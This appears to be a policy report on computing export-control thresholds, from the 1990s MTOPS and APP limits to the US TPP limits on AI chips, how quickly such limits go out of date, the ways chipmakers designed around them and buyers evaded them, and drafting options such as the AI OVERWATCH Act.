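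The bounds cross because the lower one rises as shops sell faster machines, while the computing that a given problem needs stays the same or falls as people write better programs. Every fixed use eventually drops below the lower bound, and after that no threshold can keep it out of reach. By 1995 this had happened to basic nuclear weapon design and much of code-breaking, the two uses that had justified the controls during the Cold War. The regime could continue only by giving up those uses and relying on more demanding ones. It would end when no demanding use was left, or when ordinary machines came so close to the fastest ones that there was nothing left to control.

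This logic is sound, but the measurements behind it were weak, especially for the upper bound. The requirements came from American practice, and Goodman and colleagues admitted that scientists with poor hardware may write better programs and need less computing power. More basically, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that except for nuclear weapons, the government had not worked out how specific countries might use fast computers, or at what speeds. GAO also doubted the lower bound because, according to its 1998 report on the decision to relax the controls, the study lacked evidence that the computers were uncontrollable.

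In a follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), Goodman, Wolcott and Homer concluded that the controls were still viable, "although much weaker than in the past". They could easily list military uses of computing but had trouble finding uses that were extremely important, that a country of concern would probably pursue, and that a controllable limit would seriously delay.

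### From 195 to 190,000 MTOPS

The table shows the American limits. The 1991 and 1994 limits defined a supercomputer. The later limits are the speeds above which exporters needed a licence to sell to civilian buyers in about fifty countries that concerned the US government, including China, Russia, India and Israel.

| Announced | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
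| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Over the whole period, the limit doubled about every thirteen months. According to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), most new desktop computers on sale in 2004 had between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1996 rules, many of them would have needed a licence for export to China. By 2004, the limit was 16 to 32 times the performance of such a desktop. In fiscal year 2005, the Commerce Department approved only 13 licences for listed computers, worth about $4.4 million in total.

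The 7,000 limit was at the top of the range that Goodman and colleagues had found workable, but for military buyers in the same countries the government set the limit at 2,000, less than half the range's lower bound. By the study's reasoning, a limit that low could not work, and there is some evidence that it did not. McLoughlin and Fergusson write that Russia, after several American refusals, reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers for the laboratory that had designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb. Washington demanded them back, and after two years of talks Russia agreed to move them to a commercial computing centre in the same town.

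Clusters caused more trouble for the controls than smuggling did. The government rated each computer separately, but buyers could link many small ones into a cluster. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) reports that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, when the licensing limit was 28,000. For work that runs well on a cluster, the lower bound for a threshold was therefore more than twice the limit.

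Not all work can be split between clustered machines. Officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told the auditors that clusters are harder to operate than to build. Goodman and colleagues found that some programs could not be split because every part of the calculation constantly needed results from the others, and that a rack of linked workstations was too heavy, power-hungry and fragile for an aircraft. So a country with a given number of MTOPS could have enough computing for one military purpose and far too little for another. An AI limit has the same difficulty, since scattered chips are much better suited to running finished models than to training them. Each use has its own lower bound, and a list with a single number can reflect only one of them.

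### The report to Congress

Since 1997, American law has required the president to report to Congress before raising the computer limit for this group of countries. The report must cover whether other countries can supply computers that fast, all their militarily significant uses, and the effect of those uses on American security. These subjects cover both bounds in the 1995 study. At first, a new limit could not take effect until six months after the report. The industry was moving faster than that, and in October 2000 Congress cut the wait to 60 days.

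In practice the reports dealt mostly with the lower bound. According to GAO, manufacturers told officials in 2000 that computers with eight processors and a rating of 26,000 MTOPS would be widely available early the next year, so that August officials set the limit slightly higher, at 28,000. They used the same method in 2002 when they raised the limit to 190,000, the rating of a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors.

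The report of August 2000 had much less detail on the upper bound. The 1998 study had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, and the president's report covered 22 of them. Of the 172, 47 ran on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that the government was about to release for civilian buyers. The new limit may still have been right, because if the machines really were uncontrollable, keeping the old limit would not have protected those 47 applications either. But a government that looks only at the market can always find a higher limit to set, so it will never learn that the bounds have crossed.

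In January 2001 President Clinton supported ending the controls on fast computers because they lacked a meaningful standard, but he kept them because the law required it. The law's reporting duty was meant to slow the removal of controls, not prevent it. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing that law.

### Why the Wassenaar states changed the measure

By 2004 the US government had concluded that MTOPS ranked computers badly. The main reason, given in the rule that adopted its replacement (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2006), was that MTOPS did not separate the machines that mattered most from ordinary ones. A vector supercomputer applies one instruction to a long row of numbers at once, which suits tightly connected calculations such as physical simulations. A cluster of cheap commercial processors might have the same MTOPS rating but do much worse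 on those calculations, so MTOPS arguably underrated the vector machine.

MTOPS also counted arithmetic on short numbers. Makers of cheap processors had added multimedia instructions, which did several short operations at once but were of little use for scientific work. Counting them made the rating harder to calculate and, according to the Bureau, overstated a computer's scientific ability by as much as a factor of two.

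In December 2005 the Wassenaar states agreed to replace MTOPS with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more. Its unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), a trillion such operations a second after weighting. In simplified form, the formula is:

APP = 0.9 × peak 64-bit speed of the vector processors + 0.3 × peak 64-bit speed of all other processors

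Suppose a vector computer and an ordinary one each have a peak of 2 trillion 64-bit operations a second. The vector machine has an APP of 1.8 WT and the ordinary one 0.6 WT, so under the new limit of 0.75 WT only the vector machine was listed. A vector machine reached the limit at about 0.83 trillion operations a second and an ordinary machine at 2.5 trillion.

The weights are rough corrections for the gap between peak and achieved speed. Officials based them on an analysis of applications and on results from Linpack, a standard test in which a computer solves a large system of equations. The Bureau describes 0.3 as an approximation of how ordinary machines performed relative to vector machines over a representative range of programs. Because each type of processor has a fixed weight, inspectors do not have to test every model. However, the rating differs threefold depending on whether a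 processor counts as "vector", so much depends on the legal definition of that term.

Officials chose 0.75 WT by looking at both bounds. They considered which machines the American defence and energy departments bought and used, which technology governments could still control, and what speed countries such as China could reach on their own. They also took account of Chinese clusters of commercial processors that had already made the public list of the world's 500 fastest computers. Their decision is the best-documented attempt to set a computing threshold in the way Goodman and colleagues recommended.

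### The measures that officials rejected

Officials also considered measures of memory and interconnect. The 1995 study had criticised MTOPS for leaving out the amount of memory, the bandwidth and delay of the links between processors, and the speed of data exchange with other devices. GAO repeated much of this criticism in 2000. The alternatives proposed after 1999 included formulas that counted memory or interconnect bandwidth. According to the Bureau, every alternative either relied on a quantity that nobody could define clearly enough or required even more confidential data from manufacturers than MTOPS did.

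Those were fair objections to a limit on whole computers, which buyers could order with different amounts of memory and different networks. They are weaker for AI chips. A chip's high-bandwidth memory is fixed when the maker assembles the package, and companies advertise the speeds of both the memory and the links. The definitions the Bureau published in January 2026 are fairly short, though they still leave gaps.

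Goodman and colleagues had made the more ambitious proposal of profiling each computer on several measures. Weakness on one could offset strength on another, so a computer with fast arithmetic but poor memory might still be exportable. The first American entry for AI chips later worked in a similar way, and Nvidia avoided it with the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips. Such a profile describes a computer's usefulness better than a single number does, but designers can build in whichever weakness the rules accept.

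Simpler measures were no better. Counting processors would have spared officials from raising the limit each time processors got faster, but an advisory committee of industry and government experts found that the computing world had no agreed definition of a processor. The committee also considered basing the limit on the Linpack test itself, but the result depends on the operating system, and an exporter doesn't always know which one the buyer will install. Some computer makers added that designers would find ways around any chosen test.

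Others suggested tying the limit to sales, so that a computer would become exportable once enough customers had bought it. This would have set the lower bound automatically. One government official objected that it had nothing to do with national security, which is partly right. An automatic rule can track what buyers can already get, but someone still has to decide whether the machines above that bound are worth controlling.

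### The increases since 2005

The Wassenaar states have raised the APP limit several times. They agreed on one increase in December 2009, but the president's report on it did not go to Congress until 7 February 2011, according to a notice by the Bureau of Industry and Security. In December 2021, they agreed to raise the limit from 29 WT to 70 WT. The Bureau's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) explains that 32-processor servers were approaching 29 WT and would probably exceed it with the next generation of chips, while banks, hospitals and other businesses wanted more of these servers. The states expected the new limit to leave room for a few years' growth. That appears to be the latest increase, although the members reported updates to their lists in December 2025, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes*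 (2025).

The new limit took effect in the United States on 14 March 2023, fifteen months after the agreement. The government took thirteen months to send the report, on 13 January 2023, and the law then required a two-month wait. The delay did little harm for ordinary servers, and the Bureau expected no change in the number of licence applications. The same delay would matter more for a limit on AI chips, whose speed doubles in about fifteen months.

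The limit rose about 93-fold in sixteen years, from 0.75 to 70 WT, doubling roughly every two and a half years. The MTOPS limit had doubled more than twice as fast. A measure that leaves out most improvements in cheap processors has the benefit of needing fewer revisions, but this one also left out the improvement that turned out to matter most.

### The arithmetic that the new measure ignored

The Wassenaar states stopped counting short-number arithmetic in 2005 because it gave a misleading picture of what a computer could do for weapons designers. This was right for the danger they had in mind, since short operations then served mostly for multimedia work on cheap processors, and counting them would have brought ordinary computers closer to the limit. But makers of AI chips have put most of their effort into the short formats, so the 2005 measure now leaves out nearly everything an AI developer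 pays for.

The table rates Nvidia's H100 and H20 by both measures. The Wassenaar limit applies to computers, so the table assumes that officials would add up the performance of the chips in an eight-chip server. The APP column gives a range because APP depends on whether officials use the weight of 0.3 or 0.9.

| Hardware | 64-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | APP (WT) | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
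| One H100 | 67 | 20 to 60 | 15,824 |
| Eight H100s | 536 | 161 to 482 | 126,592 |
| Eight H20s | 8 | 2.4 to 7.2 | 18,944 |

The Wassenaar measure covers some AI hardware. A server with eight H100s would exceed the limit of 70 WT because Nvidia kept 64-bit units, which scientists want and AI developers hardly use, on the H100. The H20 has almost no 64-bit units. An H20 server has about 15% of the H100 server's total processing performance (TPP) but 1.5% of its APP, and a buyer would need at least 78 H20s in one computer, and perhaps 234, to exceed the limit. A chipmaker could therefore take a chip of any speed out of the limit's reach by removing its 64-bit units, and would lose few AI customers.

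The 2005 reform had excluded low-precision arithmetic from the performance formula, so when the United States set out to control AI chips in October 2022, it needed a new entry with a formula that counted such arithmetic again.

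## How fast AI chip thresholds go out of date

The American export limit on computer speed doubled about every thirteen months between 1991 and 2002, mostly because ordinary computers kept exceeding it. The main American limit on AI chips, a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, hasn't changed since it was set in October 2022. The fastest Nvidia chip now on sale has nearly nine times the TPP of the fastest one in 2022. That could mean the limit is badly out of date, or that it restricts buyers more than ever, depending on what the limit is for and how thresholds age.

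### Four ways a threshold ages

Ordinary goods can come to exceed a threshold as they improve. Desktop computers exceeded the old limits, and gaming cards exceeded the new one almost immediately, when Nvidia released the RTX 4090, with a TPP of 5,280, in the same month as the rule. Officials can respond by raising the threshold or exempting the goods.

Better software can allow weaker hardware to train dangerous models. If researchers learn to train a given model with a third of the arithmetic, a buyer needs only a third as many chips. Officials who want to keep that model out of reach would have to lower the threshold, even as ordinary products that exceed it create pressure to raise it.

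Sellers can design a product to fit under the threshold, as Nvidia did with the A800, the H800 and the H20. This can happen within weeks, even if chips improve slowly, and changing the threshold doesn't help much if the maker has found a property that the control list entry doesn't cover.

The use that regulators fear can also change. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified its revision by citing what the chips could do in training. In its November 2026 rule, it was concerned about computing power that companies can use "to train and run" advanced models. Running a model depends much more on memory than training does, so an entry that measures only arithmetic performance can become a poor fit for its purpose even if no one builds a new chip.

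### How fast speed and memory grow

The best measurements of growth come from Del Sozzo and colleagues, who collected the specifications of 102 data-centre processors that Nvidia released up to 2025, using theoretical peak figures mostly from Nvidia's own documents. For each property they fitted the curve Y = αe^(βt), where t is the year and β sets the rate of growth, so the doubling time is ln 2 / β. For 16-bit speed, β is about 0.484, which means that speed grew 62% a year and doubled every 1.43 years.

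They made the same calculation for just the top Nvidia chip of each year. The last two columns of the table extend both sets of rates over four years.

| Property | Doubling time, all 102 chips | Doubling time, top chip of each year | Growth in four years, all chips | Growth in four years, top chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 1.43 years | 1.32 years | 6.9 times | 8.1 times |
| Memory size | 3.29 years | 2.66 years | 2.3 times | 2.8 times |
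| Memory bandwidth | 3.41 years | 2.68 years | 2.3 times | 2.8 times |

At the top-chip rates, a speed limit set level with the best chip would be an eighth of the best chip's speed four years later, while a memory bandwidth limit set the same way would still be more than a third of the best chip's bandwidth. This supports building a list around memory, though less strongly than the table suggests.

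Chip speeds may grow more slowly in future than the trend suggests. Nvidia added 16-bit arithmetic to its chips in 2016 and matrix units in 2017, and together these raised 16-bit speed about tenfold. A chip maker can make those changes only once. The research group Epoch AI had earlier found growth of 36% a year, or 3.4 times in four years. Its study covered 170 devices from several makers and tracked matrix units separately from general-purpose ones. Del Sozzo and colleagues pool the two because they compete for space on the same silicon, so a designer can trade one for the other. Pooling seems better for a control list, which has to work for whatever mix of units a designer chooses.

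Memory bandwidth, by contrast, grew faster over the last four years than the trend implied. Nvidia's newest data-centre chip, Rubin, reads memory at 22,000 gigabytes a second, 6.6 times the H100's 3,350, which is a doubling about every year and a half. A drafter who assumed in 2022 that a limit on memory bandwidth would last twice as long as a limit on processing speed would have been wrong.

The 64-bit speed of Nvidia's top chips, by contrast, peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has fallen since. The Wassenaar limit covers only 64-bit arithmetic, so newer AI chips count for less toward it.

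Thresholds also go out of date as prices fall, because more people can afford a given speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that 16-bit speed per dollar grows by about 41% a year, or nearly fourfold in four years. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let an owner keep 16 H100s undeclared. Those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If the trend holds, the same computing power would cost about $127,000 in 2029, and many more universities and small firms would reach the limit.

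### The 4,800 line against the best chip

NVIDIA (2026) announced Rubin in January, and by November it was selling in volume. The chip brought in $20 billion in one quarter, according to Shilov (2026) in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Nvidia advertises 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, but that figure relies on skipping zeros, which exporters must ignore under the American notes. Without skipping zeros, the chip does 35,000 trillion, for a TPP of 140,000 (35,000 × 4).

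| Nvidia chip | Year | TPP | Multiple of 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 4,992 | 1.04 |
| H100 | 2022 | 15,824 | 3.3 |
| B300 | 2025 | 56,000 | 11.7 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 140,000 | 29 |

BIS set the limit just below a chip from 2020, so it was already two years out of date when it was written. This was effectively deliberate, though BIS did not say so outright, because a limit set at the newest chip would have let China buy the previous one.

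Part of the rise in TPP comes from shorter number formats. Rubin is only about four times as fast as the H100 in 32-bit matrix arithmetic. Its TPP is nearly nine times as high because Nvidia put most of its effort into 4-bit arithmetic, and exporters must report whichever format gives the highest result. The effect is smaller for the B300, which does 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 36,000, and 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 56,000. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that chipmakers can keep gaining speed by shortening numbers, since there are few bits left to remove.

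### The gap between 23.6 and 3.54

The same study estimates how far American rules keep buyers in China behind. The B300, the fastest chip available in the United States, had a TPP of 56,000. The H20, the fastest chip Nvidia could sell to China without special permission under the rules of early 2025, had a TPP of 2,368, so the ratio was 23.6. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 in return for a 25% fee to the government, according to the law firm Pillsbury, and BIS made this a rule the next month. The H200's TPP is 15,832, which lowers the ratio to 3.54. By coincidence, the first rule, from 2022, left nearly the same gap, because Nvidia's H800 had the same arithmetic performance as the H100.

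The difference is smaller per dollar. The B300 provided 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20 and 2.57 times as much as the H200. This is arguably the more useful comparison for a customer who can connect many chips.

Del Sozzo and colleagues say their main assumptions are that the controls work and that nobody outside American jurisdiction makes comparable chips. They leave out memory size and bandwidth, on which the H20 does far better. Their ratio also depends on the B300's 4-bit rating, and with its 8-bit rating the gaps would be 15.2 and 2.3.

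The first assumption looks doubtful. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report that their supply-chain data shows restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling and the rest of the server, that would be the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s, or more if the chips are newer. Their public evidence includes trade records in which China counts 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan counts going to China. They acknowledge that the gap is partly innocent, since China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, and that the figures include ordinary servers. But the servers that arrived through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is hard to explain without AI chips.

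The ratios also went out of date within a year. Rubin, now on sale, has 59 times the TPP of the H20 and 8.8 times that of the H200. The January 2026 rule allows case-by-case approval for chips with a TPP below 21,000. The best available chip had 2.7 times that TPP when BIS published the rule and now has 6.7 times.

### What better software does to a training limit

A limit on training compute does not go out of date when chips get faster, because it counts operations regardless of which chip performs them. The same is true of the treaty's limit on clusters, which is set at 16 H100-equivalents of computing power. Under that limit, an owner could keep one Rubin chip undeclared but not two.

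Software improvements make these thresholds go out of date. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of ability was falling about threefold a year, with a plausible range of roughly twofold to fivefold. At the threefold rate, a developer who needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need about 3.3×10²³ next year and 1.2×10²² after four years for the same ability.

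The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues forbids most training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires no approval for runs below 10²². If better algorithms cut the compute needed to train an equally capable model threefold each year, then in a little over four years a run too small to need approval would produce a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP today. This would take 6.6 years at twofold a year and less than three at fivefold. Scher and colleagues recognize this problem, so their treaty also restricts research into better training algorithms.

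The 2024 estimate comes from models released up to 2023, and the pace since then may well be faster. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, notes that leading laboratories use AI to write code and optimise chips, and that models which build their successors without human help may be near. If AI speeds up research on algorithms, any fixed training limit will go out of date sooner, and the drafter can't know in advance how much sooner.

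Software progress also multiplies the effect of falling prices. If, after four years, a dollar buys about four times as much arithmetic and training a given model takes about 1/81 as much of it, a fixed budget can train a model that would cost about 320 times as much to train today. This is a rough upper estimate, since some of the improvements in method depend on experiments that only a large owner of chips can run.

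### What the United States changed, and why

The table lists the changes BIS made between October 2022 and early December 2026 to the numbers that determine how it treats AI chips. The classification in the last column is a judgement, and a few cases are borderline.

| Date | Change | Immediate cause | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First chip limits: 4,800 with fast links | New policy | Starting point |
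| October 2023 | Link condition dropped, density limits added | A800 and H800 | Design-around |
| December 2024 | Limit on high-bandwidth memory sold separately | Wish to slow Chinese chip production | Policy |
| January 2025 | Worldwide quotas in TPP | Wish to limit each country's total | Policy |
| January 2025 | Transistor limits for chips from foundries | Foundries had to trust their customers' figures | Evasion |
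| April 2025 | Memory and link limits, by private letter | H20 | Design-around |
| January 2026 | Easier licences below a TPP of 21,000 | Decision to sell the H200 | Policy |
| November 2026 | 12,000,000 TPP limit for data centres, quotas withdrawn | Chinese firms renting chips abroad | Evasion |

After the first rule, there were seven changes in a little over four years, about one every seven months. Design-arounds and evasion forced four of them, about one a year. The other three were policy changes, about one every sixteen months.

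BIS has changed the TPP and density limits on processors, the core of the entry, only once. A seven-month interval between changes is therefore weak evidence that chip limits can't last, because most of the changes added new kinds of control and left the old numbers alone.

The computer limits of the 1990s were usually raised because ordinary goods had come to exceed them. BIS made none of the seven changes for that reason, or because software had improved. Two things probably explain the difference from the 1990s. The exemption for gaming cards removed most of the pressure to raise the 4,800 threshold, and the US government wanted the gap with China to widen, so it had no reason to raise the threshold as chips improved.

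The one large increase, in January 2026, is better described as a change in what the government wanted than as an adjustment to technology. The H200 had not become ordinary or uncontrollable, and the rule followed a presidential announcement that came with a fee. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, nevertheless defended the increase by saying that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology", according to a BIS press release.

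Some changes involved no new number. BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the worldwide quotas. In July 2025 it allowed H20 sales to resume, three months after stopping them (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). On 31 May 2026 it confirmed that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to a company anywhere whose ultimate parent is in China. *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that a gap in enforcement may have let such companies buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips for eighteen months, though officials disputed that the gap existed. Morrison Foerster traces some of the confusion to the abandoned quotas, because it was unclear which parts of that rule still applied. A threshold can therefore also fail because the surrounding law becomes unclear, even when the technology, the software and the number stay the same.

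Officials took at least a year to respond each time. BIS took a year to close the gap that allowed exports of the A800 and H800. The press reported the H20 in November 2023, and the letters restricting it went out about seventeen months later. At the long-run rate of growth, the speed of new chips more than doubles in that time. Chinese companies could rent controlled chips abroad for four years before the November 2026 rule, which BIS (2026) says is meant to stop circumvention through remote computing.

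### Chinese chips and the lower bound

In the 1990s, analysts found the lower bound for computer thresholds mostly by looking at what shops were selling, but the lower bound for AI chips depends mainly on what China can make.

The best Chinese chip in IFP's October 2025 comparison was Huawei's Ascend 910C. IFP counts 275,000 of them as equal to 55,000 B300s, or about a fifth of a B300 each. That implies a TPP of about 11,000 to 12,000, well over twice the 4,800 limit. Del Sozzo and colleagues call the H200 only marginally more powerful than the 910C, which overstates the 910C but also puts it above the limit. If the lower bound is the best chip that a Chinese company can buy, 4,800 was already too low in 2025.

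IFP collected five estimates of Huawei's AI chip output for 2025, which ranged from 40,000 to 146,000 B300-equivalents, or 1% to 4% of American companies' production. IFP estimates that between 5% and 20% of the chips Huawei produces are usable, compared with perhaps 60% to 80% of Nvidia's. It is also uncertain whether Huawei's chips count as Chinese-made. Every Huawei AI chip that analysts were known to have opened by then contained processor dies from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC and memory from South Korea, which Huawei had stockpiled before the controls tightened. Chips made with these parts raise the lower bound only until the stockpile runs out.

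Whether 1% to 4% is too little to matter again depends on the feared use. At the lowest estimate, 40,000 B300-equivalents, a single owner of all the chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 17 days if they ran at half their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. But many buyers share the chips, and IFP says that Huawei's software is prone to malfunction, especially in large clusters. Even so, a small national output could be enough to train a few very large models, though it would not be enough to serve them to hundreds of millions of users or to run as many experiments as American laboratories do.

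Chinese demand is also evidence about the lower bound, though it is ambiguous. In autumn 2025 Chinese regulators barred companies from buying the H20. They may have thought domestic chips could replace it, which would put the lower bound above the H20's level. IFP thought it more likely that Beijing was protecting Huawei's sales or bargaining for better American chips, and expected the ban to be short.

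The separate limit on high-bandwidth memory may go out of date sooner. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, it generally allows exports of HBM2, an eight-year-old standard, and restricts later versions. Chinese companies already made HBM2 and had announced plans to ship HBM3 by 2026. If they can supply HBM3 in volume, the limit will no longer keep it from Chinese chip makers.

### When an old number still works

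If the purpose of a threshold is to keep a lead, there is a reasonable case for leaving it unchanged, because a fixed limit gets stricter every year without any further decision. The 4,800 limit allowed China to buy chips less than a third as fast as the best available in 2022, and about a thirtieth as fast in 2026. Raising the limit to keep pace with technology would have given up that advantage. On this view, the limit still serves its purpose, and relaxing it for the H200 was a mistake.

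The argument does not hold for a fixed capability, because better software brings it within reach of the permitted chips. It also depends on buyers having no other source. Del Sozzo and colleagues are sceptical of this and see little evidence that such a gap lasts. They cite Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery during the industrial revolution, which failed to stop the technology from spreading to America and continental Europe. But they also expect Huawei's production capacity to fall from 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2.2% in 2027, which partly supports the opposite view.

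In Rhodium Group's scenarios, the US lead in total computing power over Chinese companies depends heavily on Chinese chip production. If the United States enforces its controls firmly and stops licensing the H200, Rhodium expects the lead to be twelvefold in 2027. By 2030 it would be seventeenfold if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but only fivefold if it grows quickly. It would therefore be useful to know how many working chips above the limit Chinese factories produce each year, and whether the dies and memory inside them are made in China. Analysts can find out where the parts were made by opening the chips, as they have done before.

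The other thing to watch is the lag between American and Chinese models. In late 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that if American developers stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, when the best chip in America had more than twenty times the TPP of the H20. For the lag to be that small, either the difference in TPP matters much less than it seems, or Chinese developers were getting better chips by smuggling and renting. The November 2026 rule should help to show which explanation is right. If officials enforce it and the lag grows, the old threshold was worth keeping, and weak enforcement was hiding its effect. If the lag stays at a few months even though Chinese developers can no longer get the better chips, then a limit on the speed of single chips, old or new, does little to hold them back.

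## Writing an entry and its revision clause

American officials took at least a year to respond each time a chip maker or buyer found a way around US limits. Careful drafting can reduce the need for such responses, and a good revision clause can speed them up. Existing laws and proposals offer several techniques for this, and the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill now before the US Congress, combines most of them.

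### Names, numbers and dates

The simplest entry is a list of product names, like the one the United States and Japan used for supercomputers before 1991. A customs officer can apply it without measuring anything, and it never covers an ordinary product by accident. But each new product needs a new decision. Nvidia's H100, H800 and H20 would have needed three, each after the chip was on sale. It would be better to name the chip design. All three products use a design that Nvidia calls GH100, so one line in 2022 listing "any product built on GH100" would have covered them all, however much of the arithmetic capacity Nvidia disabled. This approach works badly for AD104, because an entry for that design would cover both the L4 data-centre card and the GeForce RTX 4070 Ti gaming card.

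Most entries use a fixed number because it covers products that don't exist yet. The American limit of 4,800 on total processing performance (TPP) gets stricter each year relative to the best chip, which suits a government trying to keep a lead more than a government worried about a fixed capability.

If a threshold rises on a schedule, the parties avoid repeated negotiations, but the drafters have to guess the rate. Suppose drafters in 2022 had set the 4,800 TPP limit to rise every year in line with chip speeds. At Epoch AI's estimate of 36% a year, the limit would reach about 22,300 after five years. At the 62% that Del Sozzo and colleagues found, it would reach about 53,600. Under either schedule the H200, with a TPP of 15,832, would be free to export by 2027.

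A limit can also follow the market without a forecast, for example by listing every chip with at least a tenth of the TPP of the best chip on sale. Nvidia's Rubin has a TPP of 140,000, so the limit would now be 14,000 and the H100 would still be listed. But chip makers would then move the limit with their own launches. A company could raise it for everyone by selling a handful of wafer-sized processors, unless the entry counted only chips that sell in volume. Officials would also have to agree on the best chip's TPP. Shilov, in *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option*, puts the B300's at 60,000, while Del Sozzo and colleagues put it at 56,000, so the limit in 2025 would have been either 6,000 or 5,600.

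A date of first sale is harder to design around, because a future chip cannot have a past launch date. The January 2026 rule that eased licences for the H200 requires that the chip was commercially available in the United States when the rule came out (Federal Register, 2026). A maker can respond by continuing to sell old designs or by improving a chip without changing its name, so the entry has to define how much change makes a product new. The H200 has practically the same arithmetic performance as the H100 but much faster memory, so people could reasonably disagree about whether it was a new chip.

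A rolling date, which removes chips from the list once they were first sold more than five years ago, works like a schedule of rising thresholds, except that drafters don't have to guess a growth rate. It would remove the H100 in 2027, when the chip will be just as capable of training a dangerous model as it is today.

### Clauses that depend on judgement

An "equivalent in function" clause extends an entry to products that do the same job as a listed one but fall below its numbers. Officials may disagree about which job counts. The H20 has 15% of the H100's TPP, so an official worried about training might not call them equivalent. But the H20 generates text faster than the H100 for a single user, so an official worried about running models might. Exporters need to know whether a chip is covered before they ship it. One government can publish rulings, but under an international list many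 governments would rule separately on the same chip. A drafter could reduce the disagreement by naming the job and a margin, such as 80% of the H100's speed on a stated model. The clause would then depend on achieved speed, which changes when the software improves.

A catch-all on end use covers any chip, whatever its specifications, if the seller knows of a forbidden purpose. The November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies is a far-reaching version. According to Morrison Foerster, it applies even to foreign products that contain a covered American chip, with no minimum share of American content. But it too depends on what the exporter knows. In the same rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security also required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, though it exempted many sales to American-owned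 companies there. The licence requirement suggests the Bureau did not expect a test based on exporters' knowledge to be enough.

### Manufacturing proxies and the foundry presumption

A factory knows some properties of a chip long before anyone can measure its speed. One is the process node, the generation of manufacturing technology used to make it. But phone processors also use the newest nodes, so an entry based on node alone would cover them too. Transistor count separates phone processors from AI chips better, since a recent phone processor has around 20 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the most selective of these proxies because few ordinary products use it. An entry covering every processor packaged with HBM would have included the H20 from the start, but it would leave out gaming cards and chips that keep models in SRAM.

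The United States uses these proxies to decide who must prove what. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security placed a presumption on foundries that an advanced logic chip belongs in 3A090.a. This presumption both assigns a rating and removes an exemption. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* notes that the worldwide licence requirement for 3A090.a otherwise excludes some chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres.

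The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) lists three ways to rebut the presumption: through an approved designer, an approved packaging company, or an "authorized" designer that meets stated criteria. The authorized status was partly transitional. ArentFox Schiff explains that after 13 April 2026, a designer would have kept it for only 180 days after applying for approval. Four days before that deadline, the Bureau published a rule moving the date to 31 December 2026.

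This approach puts the burden on the people who have the information. If a designer stays silent, the foundry needs a licence. Under an ordinary entry, the foundry could ship the chip without one if the designer stayed silent or made a false statement.

Scheduled increases in the transistor limits can let the foundry's test pass a die that the entry still controls. A 300 mm² die without HBM, on a process that fits 130 million transistors into each square millimetre, counts as having 39 billion transistors. That is over the 2027 limit of 35 billion but under the limit of 40 billion that applies from 2029, so the test would pass it from then on. If its performance density is 6.6, like that of Nvidia's L4, its TPP is 1,980 and 3A090.a still lists it.

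An international version would also need someone to approve the designers. If each government approved its own, it could approve any company it wanted to help.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), a bill that three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in April 2026, combines fixed numbers, a date, an equivalence clause and a revision clause. It sorts chips into two classes, and a chip belongs to a class if it meets any one of the conditions listed for that class.

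| Class | Conditions | Sales to China and other named countries |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | Classified under 3A090 or related entries, or "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to such a product | Licence needed, with certifications to Congress at least 30 days before approval |
| | TPP of 4,800 or more | |
| | TPP of 2,400 or more and density of 1.6 or more | |
| | TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 3.2 or more | |
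| | DRAM bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s, interconnect of 1,100 GB/s, or 1,700 GB/s together | |
| Restricted | TPP of 21,000 or more | Officials must refuse |
| | TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 21 or more | |
| | First marketed after 1 January 2026 and over any of the three processing limits for covered chips | |

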